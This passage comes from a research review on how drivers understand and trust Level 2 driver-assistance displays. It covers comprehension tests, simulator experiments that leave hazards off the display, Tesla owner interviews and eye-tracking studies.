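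After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The two groups gave similar answers to 16 of 17 questions about switching the system on, its indicators and what would make it hand back control. Everyone correctly said that the car responded to vehicles in front, but the AutonoDrive group was much more likely to think that it also responded to vehicles beside and behind, which it did not.

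The gap between the groups remained after the participants drove about 31 miles on a motorway with light traffic. By then, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system did not respond to vehicles at the sides, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. For vehicles behind, the figures were 89% and 69%. Drivers can evidently learn what the indicators mean and still be wrong about which vehicles the system will respond to.

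On other questions, driving the car made people less accurate. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the system would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. Afterwards, the groups differed in only three. The DriveAssist group had become more confident in five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive group had not become more cautious. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve when its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%.

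Singer and Jenness suspect that a pleasant drive raised people's opinion of the system in general, because hardly anything happened that could have corrected them. They contrast this with a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people received either an accurate description of a cruise control, one that left out some of its problems, or one that added problems it did not have. After three drives over six weeks, their beliefs had become more accurate. In a later road study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 people drove the same route ten times in two months and tended to forget limitations they had been told about but never encountered. An owner who reads once that the screen may leave out some vehicles, and then drives for months without noticing an omission, will probably forget that limitation too.

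The AAA Foundation experiment had no group with neutral materials, so it cannot show whether the DriveAssist version improved people's understanding or the AutonoDrive version worsened it. If emphasising the limits did help, teaching drivers what a display leaves out might work better than the IIHS lesson about icons. But knowing in general that a car does not respond to vehicles at the side is easier than recognising, in a moving scene, that it has missed one.

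### How much is in the name

Singer and Jenness changed the name, the wording and the demonstrator's manner together, so they could not isolate the effect of the name. *What's in a name?*, an IIHS telephone survey conducted in 2018, came closer by asking each of 2,005 drivers about two of five real system names, chosen at random, without mentioning the manufacturers. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, no more than 33% thought so. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

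The interviewers described none of the systems, so the wording of a brochure cannot explain the difference. Some people had surely heard of Tesla's Autopilot, though, so its reputation may explain part of the effect. The survey questions covered safe behaviour, not displays, so they did not test whether people who think a system sounds capable also trust its display of the road.

Recognising that a name exaggerates may not do much to stop drivers from overestimating the system. In the Cadillac experiment, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group still overestimated the system's abilities.

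### A larger test with newer panels

Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, have since tested displays on many more people. They collected 23 Level 2 displays from production and concept cars and reduced them to a few generic designs. The designs showed the gap to the vehicle ahead in three ways and the lanes in five, with or without a reminder to hold the wheel. In an online survey, 1,080 people who had used such systems each looked at one of the 45 combinations and said whether the car or the driver was controlling speed and steering.

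The drawings of the lanes and the vehicle ahead made no measurable difference to people's answers. With each drawing, more than 30% said the car was fully in charge of speed and distance, and more than 8% said the driver was. People were also divided about steering. Some of this disagreement may come from the wording, since "fully", "partly" and "jointly" can all seem reasonable descriptions of a task that the car performs under supervision. Still, if one of the drawings had made the division of work obvious, the people who saw it should have answered differently from the others.

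Adding text to an icon worked better than the icon alone. With no reminder on the panel, 82.5% of people knew they had to keep their hands on the wheel. An icon of hands on a wheel raised this to about 88%, and the icon with the text "Keep hands on steering wheel" raised it to about 94%. A panel could similarly display "No vehicle detected" where it now shows a grey icon or an empty lane. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and every design in their study included a vehicle ahead, so the survey cannot show how people interpret an empty lane.

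No published comprehension test appears to have used a production display that draws the whole surroundings, as Tesla's does. Some of the designs that Kim and colleagues used showed neighbouring lanes, but respondents saw only still images and had no road to compare them with. The nearest substitute is an experimental display that Yang, Inoue and colleagues tested in a driving simulator (*Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, 2021). It drew boxes around the objects that the software recognised, and the people who used it learned that the software could not recognise motorcycles.

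### Answering a question and noticing while driving

All these tests measure what people can work out when someone asks them, and being asked alerts them that there is something to work out. A person who cannot explain a grey icon while watching a video is unlikely to do better at 70 mph, so a wrong answer is informative. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because the same person might never look at the icon while driving, or might look several seconds too late.

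The Cadillac drive suggests that drivers do not always act on what they know. Near the end of the mapped road, the system handed back control without advance notice, using a beep and a flashing red light on the steering wheel. Nearly all the drivers had said they must be ready to take over at all times, yet about one in five took more than four seconds to take hold of the wheel. The researcher in the passenger seat may have slowed their reactions, because some drivers probably expected an expert to speak up if anything was wrong.

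Video tests can also underestimate how well drivers understand the displays. Drivers watching a video can't feel the car slow down, which would show them that the cruise control has detected something, and they lack an owner's months of practice with one panel. But practice may not help much with this problem. Safe-D's *driver training for automated vehicle technology*, a Virginia Tech project, found that time and experience with driving automation changed people's behaviour and attitudes but not their knowledge of the systems.

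A better test would observe people on real roads. In 2020, NHTSA's *Part A Addendum* described a study in which people would drive a Cadillac CT6 or a Honda Odyssey alone for about three hours while cameras recorded where they looked. The agency wanted to compare owners with newcomers and find out how often drivers were confused about what the system was doing. The results do not appear to be public. The plan covered whether a system was on and when it handed back control, but not vehicles that the software had missed.

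### From a sparse panel to a full picture

The E-Class panel showed one vehicle, while current screens may draw dozens. The ambiguity that confused the volunteers remains, but a fuller picture could make an omission easier to notice. If a screen draws nine of the ten cars around the driver, the missing tenth may stand out, whereas a grey icon on the E-Class panel is normal on any quiet road. A fuller picture would help least in the conditions of the Florida crashes, where the truck was the only vehicle that mattered and there was little or no traffic ahead to compare it with.

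A fuller display could also teach drivers to ignore missing icons. People can usually see farther down the road than the screen shows, so a driver catching up with traffic repeatedly sees vehicles a moment before they appear on the screen. After a few hundred of these delays, the driver may assume that a truck missing from the screen will soon appear too.

Manufacturers also use different signs for the same thing. Perrier, Louw and Carsten note in *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving* that some panels show that there is no vehicle ahead by greying out the car, some by showing only its outline, and others by removing it. Most people struggled with the E-Class display even though it had a sign for "none detected", so a blank space may be harder still to understand. But a greyed-out car may also confuse drivers, because Tesla's screen uses a dark grey car to show the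 vehicle ahead.

Researchers could settle much of this cheaply by repeating the IIHS experiment with a current screen. They would film the road and the screen together, remove one vehicle from the display, and ask half the participants whether they expected the car to brake for it. They would ask the other half only what they would do next, without mentioning the screen, to see how many noticed the omission unprompted.

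## Simulator experiments that change what the display shows

In a simulator, researchers can add a display, remove it or put a mistake on it while keeping the rest of the drive the same. Most have tested whether seeing what a car perceives makes people trust it. Few have left a hazard off the display and measured whether drivers responded to the hazard.

### Adding a picture of the surroundings

An early experiment tested a display modelled on Tesla's. For *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues put 30 people in a Volkswagen Passat parked in a garage and projected films of city driving onto the wall ahead. Each person took three seven-minute rides as the passenger of a simulated self-driving car, with a different display floating above the bonnet each time. One display showed a miniature world with the road, other cars and traffic lights, another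 showed a cartoon chauffeur who looked towards the same objects, and the third showed only arrows for the turn signals.

Right after each ride, people rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 4. The miniature world averaged 2.9, the chauffeur 2.7 and the arrows 2.4, but these differences were not statistically significant. They became significant only at the end, when people had seen all three displays and compared them directly. The miniature world then came first for trust, and 18 of the 30 people wanted it in their own car. By then, people knew they were judging displays, so some may have rated the miniature world high on trust because they liked it. Perceived safety is firmer evidence because it already differed right after the rides, at 3.0 with the miniature world and 2.4 with the arrows.

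People felt safer with the miniature world because of the picture alone, not because the car drove better. Each display appeared equally often with each film, so the driving was just as good with the arrows. A person had driven the car in the films, and the researchers had animated the miniature world by hand to match, without any detection software. Some participants, though, said they felt safest with no display at all.

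Mark Colley, who studies displays for automated cars, has since led several experiments with displays that draw what the car perceives over the view of the road. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. In 2020, symbols showing predictions of whether pedestrians would cross increased trust and reduced mental workload, and people who rode without them thought the car less capable. In 2021, colouring the vehicles, people and signs that the software recognised improved people's understanding of the system but did not significantly change their trust. In 2022, showing detected pedestrians together with vehicles' paths sometimes lowered trust and made the car seem less capable.

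The 2021 and 2022 displays showed the output of real neural networks, including mistakes, whereas an animator can make every object in a miniature world correct. That may be why they did less to increase trust, but they also put more on the screen, which may have had the same effect. To separate the effect of the picture from the effect of reliability, an experiment would need both a reliable car and an unreliable one, each tested with and without the picture. If people use the picture to judge the car, it should raise their trust in the reliable car and lower it in the unreliable one. If it only reassures them, it should raise their trust in both. Haeuslschmid and colleagues tested only a reliable car, for which both explanations predict higher trust.

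In the newest of these experiments, an algorithm adjusted the display to improve people's ratings of it. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, tested this on 74 people over three days. The display had 16 settings, such as whether to colour other road users and how transparent to make the colours. Participants rated each design for trust, perceived safety, workload and appearance, and the algorithm used the ratings to choose the next one. Among people whose display kept adapting, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, and perceived safety from 1.4 to 2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3. Among those whose display stayed as it was on the first day, perceived safety hardly changed.

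The experiment did not test perception errors, and all its outcomes were ratings. Choosing a real car's display from ratings alone would be risky. Flickering icons and misplaced boxes make people uneasy, so an algorithm optimized for high trust ratings could learn to fade them out or switch them off. The display would then hide the driver's best evidence that the software is making errors. A safer algorithm would also have to account for how many hazards people noticed, which ratings don't measure.

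### Displays of uncertainty

An ordinary perception display draws every icon as if the detection were certain. Some researchers have tried showing the uncertainty, with results that seem to conflict. Colley and colleagues contrast two experiments from 2013. In one, Beller and colleagues used a simple human-like symbol to show that the automation was uncertain, and drivers' trust and situation awareness both rose. In the other, Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars to show how reliable the automation was, and drivers trusted it less but took control sooner. In a later study by Peintner and colleagues, bars and percentages also lowered trust.

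The drop in trust that Helldin and colleagues found may well have been an improvement, because a driver should trust a car less when it is in difficulty, and these drivers acted on the information. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars lowered trust because they did not show the cause of the uncertainty.

Averaging may also explain part of the conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers without a symbol rate their trust in the car at a steady 6 out of 10. With the symbol, they rate it 8 while the symbol is off and 4 while it is on. If the symbol is on for a fifth of the drive, their average trust is 7.2, so the symbol seems to raise trust. If it is on for four-fifths, the average is 4.8, so it seems to lower trust. In both drives, people trusted the car less when they should have. An average over the whole drive cannot show this, so researchers need to report trust separately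 for when the system is working well and when it is not.

Kunze and colleagues studied how to show uncertainty without drawing the driver's eyes from the road. They found colour particularly effective for conveying urgency. According to the review in *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), they also tried a display that people could read with their peripheral vision, which reduced workload and improved how well people took over driving.

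All these signals require the software to have detected something to be uncertain about. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 added 30 of the 50 missing vehicles and 90 false objects. A display could draw all of these as faint icons, but the other 20 vehicles would still be absent. Some might appear if the display included objects with even lower scores, but it could not show a truck for which the software produced no candidate box.

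Even when there is a score, the icon may appear too late. In the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, the Ford did not detect the stopped car until about half a second before impact, so a faint icon could not have appeared any earlier.

A system can warn of fog or glare even when it doesn't detect the truck. But such a warning helps only when bad conditions cause the system to miss a hazard, and the Williston crash happened on a clear afternoon.

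When designers already know about a weakness, the car could warn drivers about it based on location. A car with a map could tell the driver that a junction is coming up and that the car may not brake for crossing traffic, even if it has not detected a truck. But the warning would appear at every junction, nearly always with nothing in the way, so drivers might soon stop noticing it.

### When passengers see or hear the mistakes

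Omeiza and colleagues tested what happens when a car reveals its perception errors but still drives perfectly. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes each. The car announced what was ahead and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes. On one ride, it used vague words, such as "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car. On the other two, it named each object specifically, making one error in 22 announcements on one ride and 12 in 24 on the other.

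All the errors were misclassifications. For example, the car classified a pedestrian as a cyclist, or a green traffic light as switched off. It always detected that something was there, and it never broke a traffic rule.

| Average response | Vague wording | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
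| Urge to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a button for feeling unsafe, anxious or confused | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Frequent errors made people feel less safe and more anxious than rare ones. They also felt a stronger urge to take over, but that difference was not significant. People felt about as safe with the vague wording as with specific wording that was nearly always right, even though the vague wording would have hidden any misclassifications. A carmaker that wants calm passengers therefore has little reason to reveal such errors, and a plain grey block on a screen can hide them as easily as the spoken word "vehicle".

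Frequent errors may also have kept people's eyes on the road. Omeiza and colleagues compared participants' gaze with that of a researcher who had watched the lane and the relevant road users throughout. The participants' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the ride with the most errors. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions. This evidence is only suggestive, because each version of the announcements had its own route and the standard for attentive watching was one person who knew the rides in advance.

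In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), 232 people watched short clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine driving scenes three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time, given in text and speech. The first kind of explanation was correct, and the second gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as braking for a cyclist when the car was braking for a pedestrian. The third got both wrong, so the car might be described as merging when it was braking.

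Participants' confidence in the car's driving ability fell from 5.2 out of 10 when its explanations were correct to 3.7 when they gave the wrong reason for an action and 2.8 when they also misstated the action. The share who would rely on the car in the situation shown fell from 37% to 24% and then 16%. Explanation errors that would have caused an accident if the car had acted on them lowered confidence by about another half point. Participants apparently judged the car's driving partly by its explanations, even while they watched it drive well.

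That is sensible if the explanation and the driving use the same detections. In a single large network, the description may be a side output, so it is less clear how much a wrong word indicates about the next steering command. The errors in the experiment were also unusually easy to notice, because each clip lasted less than half a minute and the explanation named an object in plain view. A person who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian can compare the two, but a missing icon does not prompt any comparison.

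Jansen and colleagues used errors closer to those of a real display. They filmed six eight-minute drives in the German city of Ulm and ran the films through neural networks that coloured vehicles, people and signs and predicted what pedestrians would do. Fifty people in the United States watched the films over three days in the role of passengers in a self-driving car. The networks made all three kinds of mistake. According to participants' comments, the networks missed people at a bus stop, marked a statue as a person and mistook street lights for signs.

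Trust nevertheless rose, from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, as did perceived safety. Jansen and colleagues think repeated exposure to the errors may have given people more realistic expectations, but their results do not show this, because they had no group without the coloured overlay and did not compare people's estimates of the networks' accuracy with the real figure. When asked whether the car recognised all vehicles perfectly in every situation, people gave average ratings of about 5.7 to 5.8, where 7 meant total agreement. They rated its pedestrian detection more favourably after the first day.

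A simpler explanation is that nothing went wrong during the drives. A human driver had taken the car safely through Ulm six times, and no missed pedestrian led to a near miss. The same thing can happen to an owner whose screen occasionally leaves out a vehicle on an uneventful commute. Some participants did notice the mistakes, and 10 of the 25 who left comments called the display unreliable. But across the whole group, three days of smooth driving outweighed the mistakes.

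False objects have received less attention. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and colleagues on a bird's-eye display of detected vehicles. The display built trust only when people could check the vehicles against the road, and it undermined trust when it showed vehicles that did not exist.

### Sorting the experiments

Most participants in these experiments were passengers, so the researchers measured how they felt, not whether they would have braked. Few experiments leave a real hazard off the display and measure how a supervising driver responds. The clearest example is *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The table lists it with the others, including two simulator studies from earlier sections.

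| Experiment | Error on the display | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haeuslschmid and colleagues | None | Passenger | Trust and perceived safety |
| Colley and colleagues | None | Passenger | Trust, perceived safety and workload |
| Colley's 2021 and 2022 experiments | Whatever the networks got wrong | Passenger | Trust and understanding |
| Beller, Helldin and Kunze | None added; the display showed uncertainty | Driver | Trust, awareness and takeovers |
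| Seppelt and Lee | None; the display showed the cruise control's limits | Supervising driver | Hazard response |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Misclassification | Passenger | Perceived safety, anxiety and gaze |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Misclassification and wrong action | Passenger | Comfort and confidence |
| Woide and colleagues | False object | User of an automated car | Trust |
| Jansen and colleagues | Omission, misclassification and false object together | Passenger | Trust and perceived safety |
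| Yang and colleagues | Omission of motorcycles | Driver | Understanding |
| Wang and colleagues | Omission, a planned path through the hazard, or both | Supervising driver | Hazard response, awareness and trust |

The drops in trust come mainly from misclassifications and false objects, which people can see on the display. They do not show that drivers lose trust after an omission, which they would first have to notice. They also do not show how people would act at the wheel, where an anxious passenger may be more alert and quicker to brake than a relaxed one.

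### Leaving the hazard off

Researchers have known for some time that unannounced failures are dangerous. Wang and colleagues cite a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later after such a failure than when driving manually. But such studies mostly measured the effect of the failure, without changing what drivers could see of the car's perception.

Wang and colleagues varied whether drivers could see the objects the car had detected and the path it planned to take. Forty-eight drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car as it drove around a town. One group saw labelled boxes around detected objects, projected onto their view of the road. Another saw a projected green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each group had 12 drivers, half driving by day and half at night.

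The car failed to respond to six hazards. Three were in plain view, including a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three were hidden at first, including cross traffic behind trees and fences at a junction without traffic lights. In each case, no box marked the hazard, the green line ran straight through it, or both. No alarm sounded. A driver took over by braking or turning the wheel more than 10 degrees.

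The planned-path line can reveal a failure that the boxes around detected objects can't. Software that misses a pedestrian draws no box, but it still draws its planned path, and drivers can see that the path is wrong if it runs through a person. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to unannounced failures.

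In this experiment, drivers took over in about 85% of the events, and the type of display made no significant difference. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that leaving a hazard off the display either makes drivers complacent or warns them. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and nine times as high for hazards in plain view as for hidden ones.

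An effect of the display could easily have gone unnoticed in groups this small. With two groups of 12 drivers and six events per driver, the display would have to cut takeovers from 85% to about 65% to give an 80% chance of a significant difference, even if every event were independent. One driver's six responses are not independent, so the effect would have to be larger than that. Wang and colleagues estimated their own chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display at 43%.

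They argue that the displays helped indirectly, by improving situation awareness. In their statistical model, the boxes raised awareness by 0.84 units compared with no display, and each unit of awareness raised the tendency to take over by 0.51. Multiplying the two gives an indirect benefit of about 0.43. For the planned path, the indirect benefit was 0.33, but the estimated direct effect was −0.34, so the total was about zero. The direct estimate was too imprecise to show that the path did any harm, which also makes it hard to claim that the path helped.

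The argument also relies on awareness ratings that drivers gave after each event. A driver who has just caught a hazard will probably report better awareness than one who has just hit a pedestrian. Part of the link between awareness and takeovers may therefore exist because the result influenced the rating. Pausing the simulator before the hazard and asking drivers what was around them would avoid this problem.

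The trust ratings, which drivers gave after events in which the car had failed to respond to a hazard, are more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car about 16 points more than those with no display, and drivers who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it 21 points more. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 91. The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, but they produced the highest awareness ratings, and adding the path lowered those ratings. A designer who chose the most trusted display would therefore be choosing one with lower awareness ratings than the boxes alone.

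Drivers trusted the car less at night, and Wang and colleagues' results table shows that they were also slightly less aware than by day. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues instead describe greater awareness at night, which they call a "night-time vigilance effect", but the table's figures fit much better with the lower rate of takeovers.

When a driver took over in time to count as a success, the simulator skipped the rest of the event, so a successful takeover in this experiment did not necessarily mean that the driver would have avoided a collision. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 0.7 g must start about one second before it would reach an obstacle to stop in time. An average so close to that limit suggests that many drivers would have hit something at that speed or had to swerve.

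The drivers also knew what to expect. Before the test, each had learned how the display worked and practised on one unannounced failure. Each then met six more in a single drive, whereas an owner may go months without meeting one. The boxes also appeared on the road itself, so a driver looking at a pedestrian could see that the box was missing. To notice the same omission on a screen in the middle of the dashboard, the driver would have to look away from the pedestrian.

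Time pressure may limit the harm a misleading display can do once the driver has seen the hazard. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave drivers spoken suggestions from an automated car and varied the system's accuracy and the time drivers had to decide. The system told drivers how accurate it was, and with more than about 3.5 seconds, they came close to the best decision given that accuracy. With less time, they tended to avoid the collision whatever the system suggested.

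That offers little reassurance about hazards that come into view earlier. At Williston, the truck was in view for roughly seven to ten seconds, long enough for the driver to consider whether the car seemed to have detected it. With that much time, a driver who greatly overestimated the car's accuracy could reasonably decide to wait for it to respond. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the system also alerted drivers to the hazard, so they never had to notice it themselves.

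Rice University's *Warning* (2019) describes an experiment in which 60 licensed drivers watched for hazards that a simulated automated car had failed to detect. The drivers often missed these hazards, and missed more as the drive went on. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers met six failures soon after a practice one, which gave them repeated reasons to stay alert. A driver an hour into an uneventful trip has had no such reasons, and the display may have been right the whole way.

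## Interviews with owners and observation on the road

Unlike volunteers in a simulator, owners have months of mostly uneventful driving in the same car. Between February and June 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands interviewed 103 Tesla users over video calls. On average, the users had driven with Autopilot for 27 months, and 82% also had FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people mentioned each one.

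Interviewees gave conflicting accounts of how Autopilot affected their attention. Forty-seven said that it made them more aware of their surroundings than when they drove themselves. One used the time to count how many other drivers were on their phones (about one in ten). *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the same interviews, quotes another who no longer had to watch the lane lines and could concentrate on "seeing threats down the road". But 46 people described complacency or the risk of it, in which drivers take their eyes off the road because Autopilot has been reliable for so long. One had gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another would answer emails for 15 to 20 seconds at a time, during which a car at 70 mph travels about half a kilometre.

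Forty-eight people had used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, some out of curiosity and some because they did not know its limits. Many of these roads have junctions, where an empty lane on the screen is least reliable. Twenty-two people described overreliance, such as counting on Autopilot when they were tired or, in one case, after "a few too many drinks".

The counts for awareness and complacency are nearly equal, but they came from different questions. People brought up awareness when asked about Autopilot's benefits and risks. The complacency answers came from direct questions, such as whether they always kept their eyes on the road. Direct questions draw out more answers, although people also find it harder to admit to reading email while driving than to praise their car. The published counts do not show how many people described both awareness and complacency, and a single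 researcher did the coding.

The participants were not typical drivers either. The Delft researchers recruited them through Tesla forums and social media. Ninety-one percent were men, and 30% were engineers. Most Autopilot owners in a separate IIHS survey were also men, so part of this imbalance may reflect who bought the cars. But people who join Tesla forums probably know more about the system's faults than other owners do, and may forgive them more easily.

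### The foam block

One driver was using Autopilot on a familiar road while talking to someone, and looked up to find a giant block of foam ahead. The driver said the car "didn't see it" and ran it over. The driver seems to have inferred this from the car's failure to react, since the account does not mention the screen. The driver was not looking at the screen or the road, so it made no difference whether the screen showed the block.

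The incident does not seem to have made this driver much more careful with Autopilot. In the same interview, the driver described being relaxed, enjoying the scenery and "letting my guard down" with Autopilot on, because it had never made as many mistakes as FSD Beta. The driver stayed alert with FSD Beta and treated supervising it "more like a job". Another participant had trusted Autopilot too much at first, but realised after hitting some debris that the car still needed watching.

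Many others also supervised the less reliable system more closely. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports that 93% of the participants trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it, while 36% distrusted FSD Beta. All 46 accounts of complacency concern Autopilot. This fits the worry that better software gives drivers fewer mistakes to learn from. However, drivers could also have stayed alert with FSD Beta because it drove on busier streets, was newer to them, or came with an email from Tesla warning that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time.

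Knowing the rules was not enough to keep people watching the road. Seventy-nine percent correctly said that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and 90% knew that it requires hands on the wheel. One owner wrote an entire email while driving a Model X, which had no camera monitoring the driver, but could not do so in a Model 3, which had one.

### What owners say about the screen

None of the 35 interview questions was about the picture of the road, so the comments on it came up by chance and cannot show how common any view is. One owner felt safer with the picture because it meant "knowing exactly what it is seeing compared to blindly believing". Another trusted version 10 of the software more than version 9 "just because it shows so much more on the screen".

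The number of objects on a screen is a poor guide to how many it leaves out. A new version may show more because the software detects more, or because designers added icons for things it already detected. Only better detection lowers the miss rate, and an owner cannot tell from a fuller screen whether detection has improved.

The first of these owners felt reassured by the screen but still supervised the car. Suryana and colleagues quote the owner as saying that when the car is too slow to brake for a stop sign, the owner brakes. On a trip to Mississippi, the car resisted a lane change by stiffening the wheel, and the owner saw, apparently on the screen, that it had detected another vehicle. The display let the owner understand a puzzling action and may have helped prevent a collision.

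Other participants found the picture visually demanding and said it distracted them from driving. Some wanted more explanation from it, and one suggested that the car display the reason for a manoeuvre, such as avoiding an object.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also used software to count how often words for transparency appeared near words for trust or safety. The software found only 27 cases, but this is weak evidence about the screen because the search terms left out "screen" and "visualization" and included "visibility", which people also use about the weather.

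Accounts of looking away are more informative, because some drivers explained how they decided that it was safe. One would look away for a couple of minutes only on a straight road with a long view ahead. Another had nodded off on highways where the road was visibly empty for ten kilometres. Both were relying on the view through the windscreen and their experience with the car. None of the accounts of looking away that Nordhoff and colleagues quote mentions the picture on the screen. They quote at most five people per theme, so other drivers may have relied on the picture, but these two did not need to see an empty lane on a screen to decide that it was safe. Judging by the view ahead is also risky, because a truck can pull out of a side road onto a highway that was empty to the horizon a few seconds earlier.

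### An earlier survey

*Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) reports a survey from April and May 2016, around the time of the Williston crash, in which 121 Tesla owners rated the usefulness of the Autopilot display at 4.04 out of 5 on average. Owners who found the display more useful also tended to find Autopilot easier to learn, but the correlation was weak (0.23), with one rating accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

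Owners who had experienced unexpected behaviour from Autopilot rated the display about as highly as those who had not. Of the 91 incidents they reported, 74% involved lanes, such as the car swerving or trying to take an exit, and 16% involved speed, such as sudden braking. That leaves few incidents in which the car failed to detect a vehicle. But such failures are harder to notice than swerves or sudden braking, so they were not necessarily rare.

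The survey also helps explain why warnings in the manual reach few people. Tesla owners were asked how often they used the manual to learn about their car's features, and their average answer was just above "rarely". They relied much more on online sources. The manual warns that some vehicles may not appear on the screen, but many owners will therefore see this warning only if someone repeats it online.

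In another experiment in the thesis, people watched driving videos in which coloured highlights marked the vehicles that the car had detected. In some scenes, a vehicle directly ahead had no highlight. People who saw the highlights matched their trust more closely to how well the car was performing, which may support the owner who preferred seeing the car's perception to "blindly believing". However, Dikmen found no major safety benefit.

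### Mistakes that owners noticed

A few participants described noticing what the software had missed. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, quote one who was using FSD Beta when a passenger noticed an object in the road. The driver took over and later showed the interviewer a video of the incident, pointing out that the screen had drawn nothing there. The display clearly omitted a real hazard and did not help the driver catch it. The driver may have noticed the omission only when watching the video.

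Another driver had stopped at a rural railway crossing without gates while a train went through. When the driver switched on FSD Beta, the screen drew the train as a line of semi-trucks. Then the trucks disappeared from the screen and the car began to accelerate towards the train. The driver braked immediately.

The wrong icon was harmless in itself, because a row of trucks is also a good reason to wait. The icons' disappearance just before the car moved matters more, because it suggests that the display and the driving software stopped detecting the train at the same time. A driver watching the screen might have had a moment's warning, but this driver reports braking when the car accelerated, so it is not clear that the disappearance helped. The comparison between the screen and the road was also unusually easy, because the car was standing still and the train was in full view.

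In a third case, a truck with a long, empty flatbed trailer began to move into the car's lane on a highway, and the driver of the car had to brake. The driver said the car "didn't realize that it was a really long trailer", but did not say what was on the screen. If the software had detected the cab but not the trailer, the display could have shown a truck but left the space beside the car empty.

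In one account, however, the car may have detected crossing traffic before its driver did. The driver was crossing an intersection on a green light when Autopilot suddenly braked, and was confused until another car sped across in front. The braking could have been a chance false alarm, but the story helps explain why some owners come to trust the car's perception more than their own.

False alarms had a clearer effect on what drivers did. One owner stopped using the system for about a month after the car braked hard on an open interstate and a vehicle behind nearly hit it. Others no longer used it when traffic was behind them. No driver quoted said they gave up the system because something was missing from the screen.

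### Nine drivers after a week with Autopilot

The Delft participants had learned about the system's mistakes over months or years. *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) describes what people understood after five days. Ten commuters in Iowa, all of whom had adaptive cruise control in their own cars, took two training sessions on how to operate a Tesla Model S and then drove it to work and back for a week. Afterwards, nine of them answered questions about what the car would do in various situations.

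Eight of the nine owners knew that they should not use the system on ice, but only two knew that the car would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four thought it would respond to all three. One thought it would handle roundabouts and red lights but not intersections, because there would be no lane markings to follow. The other two said they did not know, which is a fairly safe answer, since an unsure driver is likely to brake.

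The drivers had little chance to learn the right answers, because the researchers had told them to use Autopilot only on a divided highway. The four who answered wrong had watched the car follow traffic well and assumed it could do more. In the same way, drivers could overestimate how well a display shows crossing trailers.

The results are also older than they look, because the drives probably took place in 2019 or earlier. Salehi and colleagues used a car with Enhanced Autopilot version 2 and cite a 2019 paper by two of the same researchers when describing it. Some answers that were wrong then would be right for a newer Tesla. For example, Delft participants reported in 2022 that FSD Beta stopped at red lights, though not always. The particular beliefs are therefore out of date, but drivers may still generalise from easy roads. The study had only nine participants, so it can show that such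 misunderstandings occur but not how common they are.

### Where drivers look

Eye-tracking studies do not depend on what drivers remember or are willing to admit. Ebel, Berger and colleagues analysed 10,139 episodes in which people used the central touchscreen of a Mercedes test car while driving (*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, 2022). The average glance at the screen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control on than in manual driving, and 20% longer when the car was also steering. With both on (Level 2), the odds of a glance longer than two seconds were 3.6 times as high as in manual driving. If 5% of manual episodes included such a glance, about 16% of Level 2 episodes would.

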